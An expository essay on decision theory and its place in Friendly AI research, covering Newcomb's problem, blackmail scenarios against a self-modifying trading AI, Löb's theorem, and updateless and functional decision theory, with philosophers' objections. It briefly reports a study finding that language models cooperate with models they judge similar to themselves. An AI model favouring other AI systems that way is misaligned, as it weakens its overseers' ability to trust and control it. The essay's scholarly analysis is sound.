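# Decision-theory problems that may need mathematics, and their role in Friendly AI

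## Why designers of Friendly AI took up decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most of the theory concerns single acts, such as whether to accept a bet or buy insurance. Some of its problems are meta-level and concern how to choose in the first place: whether to follow a rule fixed in advance, how to answer someone who can predict one's reasoning, and whether to hand one's affairs to a successor who thinks differently. Philosophers have argued over a few of these meta-level problems since the late 1960s. In the 2000s, people who hoped to design an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, and who worried about what it would do, also became interested in the problems.

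The best known of these people was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" for the machine he wanted to build. He came to think that building one would require solving several problems in decision theory, and that the solutions would have to be mathematical.

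### What "Friendly" meant

KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for the general public, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humans and humanity. The capital letter marks a technical term, and whether a machine is Friendly doesn't depend on its manners. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes the cognitive architecture that Yudkowsky thought would produce a benevolent AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addresses the AI's objective, which he called Friendliness. It proposes, in outline, that the AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and had lived longer together. Friendliness philosophy is the conceptual work on what Friendliness is and what it requires.

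Decision theory became relevant only with self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that machines able to improve their own design might quickly become much more intelligent than people, and Yudkowsky guessed that the first AI to pass some threshold of self-improvement would leave every rival behind. If so, the designers get one attempt, and the machine that ends up with the power is a distant descendant of the one they wrote. *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a MIRI essay by Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, therefore lists as one requirement for a Friendly AI that it stay beneficent while it rewrites its core algorithms.

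Yudkowsky argued informally that an AI could keep its goals while modifying itself. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he knows what the pill does and does not want people to die. An AI that judges every proposed change to itself by its present goals should likewise refuse a change that would corrupt those goals. But in 2011 Yudkowsky conceded that he could not make this argument formal. The standard mathematics of rational choice goes into an infinite loop when the agent considers modifying the part of itself that does the modifying.

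He wanted anyone with a design for a self-improving AI to show that its goals would remain stable through a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of damaging the goals, the chance that they survived all of them would be (1 − 10⁻⁹) raised to the power 10⁹, or about 37%. The error rate would therefore have to be well below one in a billion. Ordinary testing could hardly certify that, which is part of why the institute looked to proof. But before designers can prove anything about an AI's decision procedure, the algorithm that turns its information and preferences into a choice, they must have written it down.

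The wish for an explicit procedure was accompanied by a prediction from Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. He argued that as computing resources grow, AI systems will tend towards full economic rationality, which means having a set of beliefs, a utility function, and a rule for acting on the two. The institute was less sure. A list of open problems that Muehlhauser drew up in 2011 included the question of whether a transparent design of this kind is the only safe one. Developers later built the most capable AI systems by training large neural networks, without writing down a decision procedure. Researchers still dispute whether the older programme helps to make such systems safe.

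Trying to define a Friendly AI's goal also led to decision theory. *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, a reading list on Yudkowsky's web forum Less Wrong, held that the main mystery was what the AI should aim at, and that efficient programming could wait until somebody knew. Its best guess at a useful first step was to develop decision theory far enough to define what an arbitrary program prefers, in a sense general enough to cover human beings. One reader objected that the list was all pure mathematics, with nothing on existing AI, and that the forum risked becoming a mathematical social club. The list's author replied with a thought experiment in which a designer has an oracle that settles questions of proof, and a million human minds running as software, available for any experiment. The designer still would not know how to begin, because nobody has said what the AI should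 do with all that data. This is a good answer to the idea that predicting people better would be enough, but it does less to show that the missing definition will come from decision theory in particular.

### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

The standard account of rational choice begins with two sets of numbers: utilities, for how good each outcome is, and probabilities, for how likely it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability:

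EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

An agent is offered a bet that wins $300 with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses $60. If the agent's utility is money, the bet has an expected value of $75 − $45 = $30 and declining has a value of $0, so the agent accepts.

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that the rule follows from four conditions on an agent's preferences. The agent can rank any two gambles, its rankings never run in a circle, it considers no outcome infinitely better than another, and it does not reverse its ranking of two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Such an agent behaves exactly as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

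The word "given" is ambiguous here. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the weights are ordinary conditional probabilities, P(outcome | act), so the agent in effect works out how good the news would be that it had performed the act. In causal decision theory (CDT), the weights are P(outcome | do(act)), the probability of the outcome if something outside the system set the act and changed nothing else except the act's effects. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

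In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) uses structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes and a random term, to define exactly how conditioning on an act differs from intervening on it. Conditioning means looking only at the agents in the population who perform the act. Intervening means deleting the equation for the act, substituting the chosen value wherever the act appears in the other equations, and leaving everything else unchanged.

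Sjölander's running example is the smoking lesion problem, in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and to get cancer. In the purest version, smoking does no harm. Some made-up figures show how the two theories lead to different choices. Half the population has the lesion. Of those with it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer; of those without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Within each group, smokers and non-smokers have the same risk of cancer. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

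Among smokers, four in five have the lesion, so 42% get cancer. Among non-smokers the figure is 18%. An EDT agent that knows only these frequencies compares 10 − 42 = −32 for smoking with −18 for abstaining, and abstains. Intervening on smoking doesn't change how common the lesion is, so the risk is 30% either way. A CDT agent therefore compares −20 for smoking with −30 for abstaining, and smokes. Most people side with CDT here, because abstaining doesn't improve the agent's health and is only evidence of better genes. Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence", which holds that the lesion can influence a deliberate choice only through a desire to smoke. On this view, an agent that notices the desire already has the evidence that it may have the lesion, and its choice whether to smoke adds none.

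Sjölander also has two complaints about the literature that matter to anyone who wants to program either rule. Decision theorists describe the probabilities as subjective but rarely explain formally how the agent's model relates to the world. They also declare that one theory performs better than another without defining performance. A human reader can overlook these gaps, but in a program the agent's model is a data structure, and somebody has to specify what goes into it.

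### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the case that divides EDT from CDT most sharply. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Earlier, a highly reliable predictor forecast the choice. If it forecast that the player would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it forecast that the player would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The contents are fixed by the time the player chooses, and the player does not know the forecast.

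| Player's choice | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, whichever way the player chooses, and let utility be money. For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

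The agent takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate. If the predictor's accuracy is p, taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever p × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is true for any p above 0.5005.

A CDT agent instead treats the probability that the opaque box is full as a fixed number q, because its choice cannot now cause money to appear or vanish. Taking only the opaque box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The agent takes both because doing so is worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

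One-boxers argue that people who take only the opaque box nearly always win a million. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has decided to reward a certain kind of person, and that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whether or not it held the million. Nozick remarked that nearly everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split about evenly on what it is. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. Sjölander cites the philosopher James Joyce, who said in 1999 that he was convinced CDT gets the case right, and Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, who said in 2020 that EDT does. He notes that neither verdict comes with a formal justification.

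The philosopher Simon Burgess has drawn attention to the period before the forecast, when the player can still influence the character that the predictor will examine. Committing to one box at that stage has an ordinary causal effect on the money. Under CDT's formula, the commitment is worth $990,000, while a settled intention to take both boxes is worth $11,000. Once the boxes are closed, the same formula favours taking both. A CDT agent therefore has good reason to turn itself, before the forecast, into an agent that will not follow CDT when it chooses.

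For a human player, the predictor is fictional or at best a very good psychologist, but anyone with a copy of a computer program's source code could predict its decision by running it on the same input. Designers of AI therefore took an interest in the whole class of Newcomblike problems, in which something in the world depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's decision procedure.

### What there is to choose

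Burgess's observation depends on changing what is chosen, from an act to a standing rule. Several further changes of that kind are possible, and an AI that can read and write programs could face all of them.

| What the agent has to settle | An example |
|---|---|
| An act | Whether to take one box or both, now that the boxes are closed |
| A policy | Which act to perform after each observation it might make |
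| A decision procedure | Whether to go on running CDT or to replace its own code |
| A reply to another's procedure | How to deal with a program whose source it has read, and which has read its own |
| Trust in a successor | Whether to switch on a more capable AI whose acts it cannot foresee |
| A choice between theories | What to do while it is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct |

Choosing a policy instead of an act is a small mathematical change. A policy is a function from observations to acts, so an agent with two possible acts and ten possible observations has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies to compare. Each policy has an expected utility, and the agent can choose the policy with the highest, as before.

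An agent considering a rewrite of its own evaluator has to predict what the new evaluator will do, including which further rewrites it will accept and what those will do in turn. The procedure that does the maximizing is then one of the options being compared, which the expected-utility formula does not provide for. When other agents are involved, a procedure can also matter apart from any act it produces, because another agent may have read it and responded. A designer who builds a machine smarter than himself cannot check its choices by working them out beforehand, because if he could, he would not need the machine. Uncertainty about which decision theory to use is also awkward to handle, because the usual tool for handling uncertainty is itself a decision theory.

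### Why verdicts were not enough

A philosopher can defend a verdict on one case at a time, but a programmer needs a rule that takes any description of a situation and returns an act, even in situations the rule's writers did not foresee. Many people think that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and they can give decent reasons for each. EDT in its plain form recommends taking one box and not smoking, while CDT recommends taking both boxes and smoking. A programmer who wants one box and smoking therefore needs a third rule. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory was an attempt at such a rule, and updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are later attempts from the same circle.

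Stating a problem formally can also show that two sides are answering different questions. David Wolpert, who works on the mathematics of inference, and the physicist Gregory Benford argue that the usual wording of Newcomb's problem leaves out relevant details. There are two natural ways to fill them in, and each gives a well-defined game. Taking one box is optimal in one game, and taking both is optimal in the other. This analysis may not settle Newcomb's problem, but nobody could have established it by comparing intuitions.

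In MIRI's essay, Muehlhauser described a historical pattern in which questions move from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. His main example was causation. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some concluded that it was impossible, or possible only by experiment. In the 1990s Pearl and others used a mathematics of probabilities on graphs to show that one can sometimes infer causes from data without any experiment. Engineers then wrote software that does it in seconds. Elsewhere Muehlhauser added the examples of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who turned a vague idea of rational preference into axioms and a theorem, and Claude Shannon, who did something similar for information in 1948. He thought most problems of Friendly AI were still at the stage of philosophy. When he called Friendly AI mostly a mathematical problem, he meant that the next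 job was to formalize those problems and then solve them, and that the institute needed mathematicians more than programmers.

Three or four successes picked in hindsight do not establish a general rule. In the same essay, MIRI warns that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into machines. Its example is Solomonoff induction, a prediction scheme that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Able people have claimed that it completely solves the problem of inductive inference, but MIRI argues that the formalism leaves something out, for relatively subtle reasons. Such a mistake would set most fields back by a few years, but with a self-improving AI it might be fatal. MIRI describes work under that condition using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "philosophy with a deadline".

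Muehlhauser at first went further and wrote that the formalization would probably require inventing "new fundamental math". Vladimir Nesov, who worked on decision theory on Less Wrong, objected. He thought existing mathematics was powerful enough to express most problems. He expected any clarification of Friendly AI to involve substantial mathematical developments, but given the current confusion, he thought it was premature to call them fundamental, which suggested something on the scale of category theory. Muehlhauser agreed and withdrew the word "fundamental", though he kept "new". Yudkowsky's guess, from 2011, was close to Nesov's. He did not expect anything like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He thought about 95% of the difficulty would lie in finding out which theorem was true and worth proving.

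A more modest case for mathematics still holds after the correction. It assumes only that words alone will not produce an account exact enough to build from. The fields that looked useful on that basis already existed: logic, probability, computability, and the theory of formal languages.

In his 2011 lists of open problems, Muehlhauser named several in safe design. One was to develop a reflective decision theory, which an agent could apply to changes in itself. Another was to fix timeless decision theory's known bugs, which involved blackmail and an agent's reasoning about its own choice between $5 and $10. A third was to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed. He warned that all of these were far from mathematically precise and that stating each problem was itself part of the problem.

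In 2012 he wrote *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, which proposed a document that would define the problems as formally as possible. He budgeted two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000 for other contributors. He admitted that the institute had so far explained little of its technical agenda, and thought much of it should stay secret for the same reason one might withhold the DNA sequence of an artificial virus. A public agenda followed in Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It lists decision theory and logical uncertainty under highly reliable agent designs, alongside realistic world-models and "Vingean reflection", the problem of reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself.

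### Löb's theorem

One obstacle came from mathematics established long before this work. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms govern zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and they include the principle of induction. By induction, a property holds for every number if it holds for zero and if, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. A statement is provable in Peano arithmetic if there is a finite list of formulas ending in that statement, where each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic. A computer can check such a list.

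Formulas and lists of formulas can be coded as numbers, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. "There is a proof of P" thereby becomes a claim about numbers, which one can write in the language of arithmetic itself. The usual abbreviation is □P. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is this:

If Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then Peano arithmetic proves P.

For example, let G be Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted. A mathematician who trusts Peano arithmetic will accept the statement "if G is provable, then G" on that trust alone, without learning anything about primes. But by Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic could prove that statement, it could also prove G, and the conjecture would be settled without any work on primes. The theorem also applies when G is replaced with "0 = 1". Proving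 "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the axioms are consistent, because it means they never lead to 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", or □L → P. Suppose that L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, and so is □L, since one can always verify a given proof inside arithmetic. Therefore P is provable. This reasoning works within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □L → □P. Adding the theorem's hypothesis, □P → P, gives □L → P. This is equivalent to L, so L is provable. Then □L is provable as well, and P follows.

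A self-improving AI that plans to act on whatever its reasoning system proves has reason to establish that those proofs lead only to true statements. But the system cannot prove, for every statement P, that P is true if provable, without also proving every P, including the false ones. In 2011 Yudkowsky said that he did not know how to build a self-modifying AI that would not delete its own proof system after inspecting it and finding no grounds to trust its results.

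## An agent that is blackmailed and can rewrite itself

A poor decision theory would do less harm if agents using it could notice its faults and switch to a better one. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an AI might fail to do this even if it could freely rewrite its own code. Their example is an AI that has become very rich by trading on the stock market. An AI researcher, famous for her honesty, gets hold of its source code, which lets her predict perfectly how it would react in a simple situation. She tries to extort money from it, and the paper describes three ways she might do this.

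### A scandal

In evidential blackmail, an agent has heard rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. She sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Otherwise she sends nothing. In the message, she describes this arrangement and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal which of the two conditions holds.

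An EDT agent pays. Given the message, paying would mean that there is no scandal and that the agent loses only $100 million. Refusing would mean that there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, and an agent that reasons this way will hear from the researcher almost every time. If the agent is disposed to pay, she sends the message whenever there is no scandal, and when there is one, the agent loses the $150 million anyway. If it is disposed to refuse, she writes only when there is a scandal. The expected losses are:

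Disposed to pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
Disposed to refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

Scandals are equally common for both agents. The disposition only settles whether the message comes with good news or with bad.

The tickle defence, which can save EDT from the wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem, does not help here. Even if this agent knew its own motives completely, it would still know from an honest message that refusing goes with a scandal and paying goes with none. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe a version called XOR blackmail, in which the bad news is a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000 and the letter asks for $1,000. They consider this problem a decisive objection to EDT. A CDT agent refuses in both versions, because paying would not prevent the scandal or the infestation.

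### A virus

In counterfactual blackmail, the researcher writes a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day and then activates unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse, so she will release it only if she is quite sure the agent will pay.

Once she has released the virus, a CDT agent loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. She released the virus because she could work this out from the agent's code. She would have left the agent alone if it were going to refuse.

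With enough warning, a CDT agent can protect itself. If it rewrites itself to refuse all such demands before the blackmailer obtains its code, she will read the code of an agent that refuses. Burgess makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, and so far it suggests that an agent able to edit itself will be fine.

### A stolen program

In retro blackmail, the researcher has stolen a copy of the agent's original source code, and the agent knows this. The agent can then rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this too, and has to predict from the original code whether the agent will do so.

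If the original program would rewrite itself to refuse, the blackmailer will predict this and not release the virus. A CDT agent still does not rewrite itself, because her prediction depends on what the stolen copy does when she analyses it, and nothing the agent does now can causally affect that copy.

| | She predicts that the agent will rewrite itself | She predicts that it will not |
|---|---|---|
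| The agent rewrites itself to refuse | No virus: $0 | Virus, and the agent refuses: −$150 million |
| The agent leaves itself alone | No virus: $0 | Virus, and the agent pays: −$100 million |

The CDT agent treats the column as already settled, so it concludes that leaving itself alone is never worse than rewriting itself and may be $50 million better. But the program she is analysing is the same program making the choice, so only the top-left and bottom-right outcomes can occur, and the CDT agent ends up in the bottom right. More warning would not have helped, because from the moment the agent starts running, its original code is a fact about the past.

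### Why the agent declines the repair

Soares and Fallenstein explain this with a simpler case. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A CDT agent is going to play this game against a copy of itself, in four steps:

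1. At time 1, the agent may rewrite itself.
2. At time 2, somebody copies it.
3. At time 3, each of the two agents may rewrite itself.
4. At time 4, they play.

At time 1, a rewrite will carry over into the copy. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and it will get 2. If it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1, so CDT recommends the rewrite. At time 3, the copy is a separate machine, so the agent treats the probability p that the copy cooperates as fixed. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, which is larger for every p. CDT now recommends defecting without a rewrite, and the copy, in the same position, reaches the same conclusion.

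The agent wants the same things at time 3 as at time 1, but it treats a different set of events as depending on its choice. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A CDT agent's optimization target can change while its preferences stay fixed, because at each moment the agent considers only what it can cause from then on.

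Such an agent has a reason to stop the drift. If it can rewrite itself at time t, CDT recommends that it become an agent that always does what would have been best as judged from time t. The new agent does well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after t, but badly in those that began earlier. Anyone who has the original source code can set up one of the problems it does badly in.

A decision procedure is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls such a procedure "self-recommending". CDT is not reflectively consistent, since an agent using it rewrites itself at time 1. The replacement procedure seems to be, because an agent whose standard is fixed at time t has no reason by that standard to change again. So an agent can be reflectively consistent and still permanently use a procedure that a blackmailer can exploit.

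Many decision theorists accept that it is rational to defect against one's own copy. The case for cooperating does not depend on exact copies or perfect predictors, which may be very rare. If the other player makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite choice 10% of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while defecting has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI could be in this position with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict much of what it does.

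Copies are also common when agents are software. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of large language models, finds that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate with each other. It measures similarity partly by how often two models choose the same answers to a set of Newcomblike questions, including one about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Two models answering at random would agree on about 34.1% of the questions, so only agreement above that level is evidence that they reason alike.

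### Choosing a policy

The repair for counterfactual blackmail is easier to see in a problem without a blackmailer. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes an offer from Omega, an imaginary superintelligence that predicts people reliably and tells the truth about its games. Omega has flipped a fair coin. If it had come up tails, Omega would have paid the agent $1,000,000, provided Omega predicted that the agent would hand over $1,000 if the coin came up heads. The coin came up heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000. Vladimir Nesov had independently come up with the same problem, which is known as counterfactual mugging.

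By the time Omega asks, the agent knows that it will not get the million, and paying gains it nothing. Both a CDT agent and an EDT agent refuse. Before the coin falls, the comparison is different:

Policy of paying on heads: ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500
Policy of refusing on heads: $0

Yudkowsky thought paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. He wanted the agent to decide as if it did not know how the coin had landed, though he could not define this formally.

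An agent that uses policy selection picks the policy with the highest expected utility, judged before it has observed anything, and then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it actually makes. This usually gives the same act as ordinary updating. Where the two differ, policy selection does better on average, because the agent has compared every policy, including the one an updating agent would follow.

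In the virus case, a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing, so the agent refuses even when the virus is already in place. This assumes that the blackmailer would never release the virus against an agent that was certain to refuse. If she would do so with probability q, refusing has an expected cost of at least 150q million dollars. An agent that selects policies has no fixed rule against giving in to threats, so it would pay if q were above two thirds.

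Policy selection also corrects EDT's choice in the scandal case. An EDT agent that chooses its policy before any message arrives compares $100.2 million with $0.6 million and refuses. But an agent that uses CDT to evaluate its policies still pays in retro blackmail, because the researcher already has her copy of the code when the agent chooses, and CDT treats the copy's policy as independent of the agent's.

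### Choosing for every copy

An agent using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) considers an act by imagining that the algorithm it runs gives a different output, rather than that its own body or hardware does something different. The imagined output changes wherever the algorithm runs, so in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates for purely selfish reasons.

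According to Yudkowsky, TDT also handles Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces will take him to town only if the driver predicts that he will pay $100 once they arrive. A CDT agent would not pay after reaching safety, so the driver leaves it to die, whereas a TDT agent pays and lives. However, TDT applies only where the other party's behaviour depends in a simple way on the agent's own choice, and it gives no general reason to pay in counterfactual mugging.

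Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, combined the change in what the agent supposes with the refusal to update. The result became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return a string Y. The world is a program that calls S somewhere inside it, or several programs if the AI is unsure which world it is in. The AI has preferences about how these programs run. For each possible output Y, it estimates how they would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility:

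Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how all the programs run, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if the output is Y, and U(E) is its utility.

Dai writes counterfactual mugging, with smaller stakes, as a short program that takes the result of the coin flip as input. On heads, the program calls S and deducts $100 from the AI's balance if S pays. On tails, it calls Omega's prediction of what S does on heads and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts that S pays. The AI has seen heads, but it still gives each run of the program a weight of one half because its output affects both. Paying gains the AI $4,950 on average if the prediction is reliable.

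An agent that never updates still uses its observations, since they are the input to its policy, but it never discards the possibilities they rule out. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. The AI has to state the probability that the next ball drawn is red, and it scores better the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The best function from past draws to predictions gives the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball, just as ordinary updating does. Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, and in 2010 he changed it to choose the whole policy at once.

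In retro blackmail, a UDT agent considers what happens if its algorithm refuses to pay. The researcher's copy of the algorithm then refuses too, so she releases no virus. If the algorithm pays, the copy also pays, and the agent loses $100 million. The agent therefore refuses, and it doesn't need to rewrite itself to do so.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later statement of the same approach, written for philosophers. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a decision as the result of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should choose whichever result would turn out best if the function gave it everywhere that anything computes it. They claim that an agent following this one rule gets more utility than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, more than an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem, and more than either in Parfit's hitchhiker.

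*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) separates the two ideas that UDT combined. An agent can evaluate an option by conditioning on it, by intervening on it causally, or by intervening in a model that includes logical connections as well as causal ones. With each method, the agent may or may not take its observation into account first, which gives six theories. For example, updateless CDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, while updateless EDT recommends taking one box and cooperating.

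### The philosophers' objections

Academic decision theorists have mostly been unpersuaded. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he explains that the paper was rejected mainly over its clarity and accuracy, though he also thinks the theory is wrong.

Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once and is certain never to face such a situation again. The blackmailer predicts people very well but can make mistakes, so even a follower of FDT might receive the demand. Under FDT, the right choice is to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the demand has already arrived and avoiding it is no longer an option. He concedes that this is not much of an argument, since neither side can prove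 its verdict from neutral premises.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb in either box. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note explaining what she did. Nobody else remains in the universe, so the choice cannot affect anyone's later behaviour. An agent that follows FDT takes Left.

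The recommendation follows from the same calculation as in counterfactual mugging. An agent disposed to take Left has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning, and an agent disposed to take Right is almost certain to pay $100. Left is the better disposition unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. But this agent can see the bomb, so it knows what each act will bring. MacAskill proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who knows this for certain should take the act that brings the most utility. He thinks any acceptable decision theory must respect this principle, and FDT does not.

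One reader of Schwarz's post defended FDT by pointing out that if the predictor is perfect, the cases in which FDT does badly cannot occur. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible, so they can. Another reader argued that an agent facing blackmail cannot assume that it is the real agent, because it may be the one in the blackmailer's prediction, and whether it pays decides which it is. Schwarz said he was quite sure that he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. The reader's idea resembles Soares and Fallenstein's remark that an updateless agent acts as if it cannot tell whether it is seeing the virus or is only part of a prediction. This is a helpful description of what the agent computes, but a much weaker reason for someone looking at a real bomb to act that way.

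Levinstein and Soares look for cases on which intuitions divide less than they do on Newcomb's problem. In Death in Damascus, Death tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. Death is a perfect predictor and chose yesterday which city to wait in. The man values his life at $1,000 and can flee to Aleppo for $1. If he is 90% confident that he will stay, CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. This makes him more inclined to flee, but as he grows more confident that he will flee, staying looks better. On James Joyce's version of CDT, he ends up 50.05% confident that he will stay and may do either. He pays a dollar to die in Aleppo nearly half the time. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the work, adds that the price of the pointless journey could be as high as one likes. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists do not accept that CDT goes wrong in the well-known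 cases of this sort.

### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on FDT agents getting more utility. Schwarz points out that this depends on when one starts counting. Once blackmail has begun, agents who pay do better, but agents known to refuse may do better over a whole life because they face fewer demands. He grants that an engineer choosing which agent to build would care about the lifetime total. Even by that measure, FDT agents could do worse if somebody rewarded CDT agents and punished FDT agents solely for their decision theory.

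The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, imagining a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A reply to the post on Less Wrong says one can invent such a world for any theory, which is why only "fair" problems count. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. Schwarz asks what kind of dependence this is. A causal decision theorist will say Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the result depends partly on what is in a closed box. No neutral definition of fairness has settled the dispute.

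Schwarz also gives a case in which nobody is punished for following a particular theory. A man would be miserable if he had children, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. A CDT agent in his place stays childless and happy.

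Sjölander (2026) explicitly measures a theory's performance by imagining it enforced on a whole population, for instance through education, and comparing how well people fare on average. He also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent maximizes its own model of what its utility would be under each act, and shows that it is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. A measure like this makes the comparison definite, though a critic can still ask why success across a population should decide what one person does in front of a bomb. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) put FDT into direct competition with other theories in a simulation and argued that its advantages were robust. Schwarz doubts that evolution would need FDT, because a CDT agent will cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin, and will refuse blackmail if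 it is proud.

For the trading agent, that would mean a utility function that values the pride lost by giving in to the virus at more than $50 million. The designers would have to put this into the original program, where the researcher would find it. This seems a workable defence against her. But the agent would also refuse when refusing was a mistake, for example when a blackmailer releases viruses regardless of what she predicts the agent will do.

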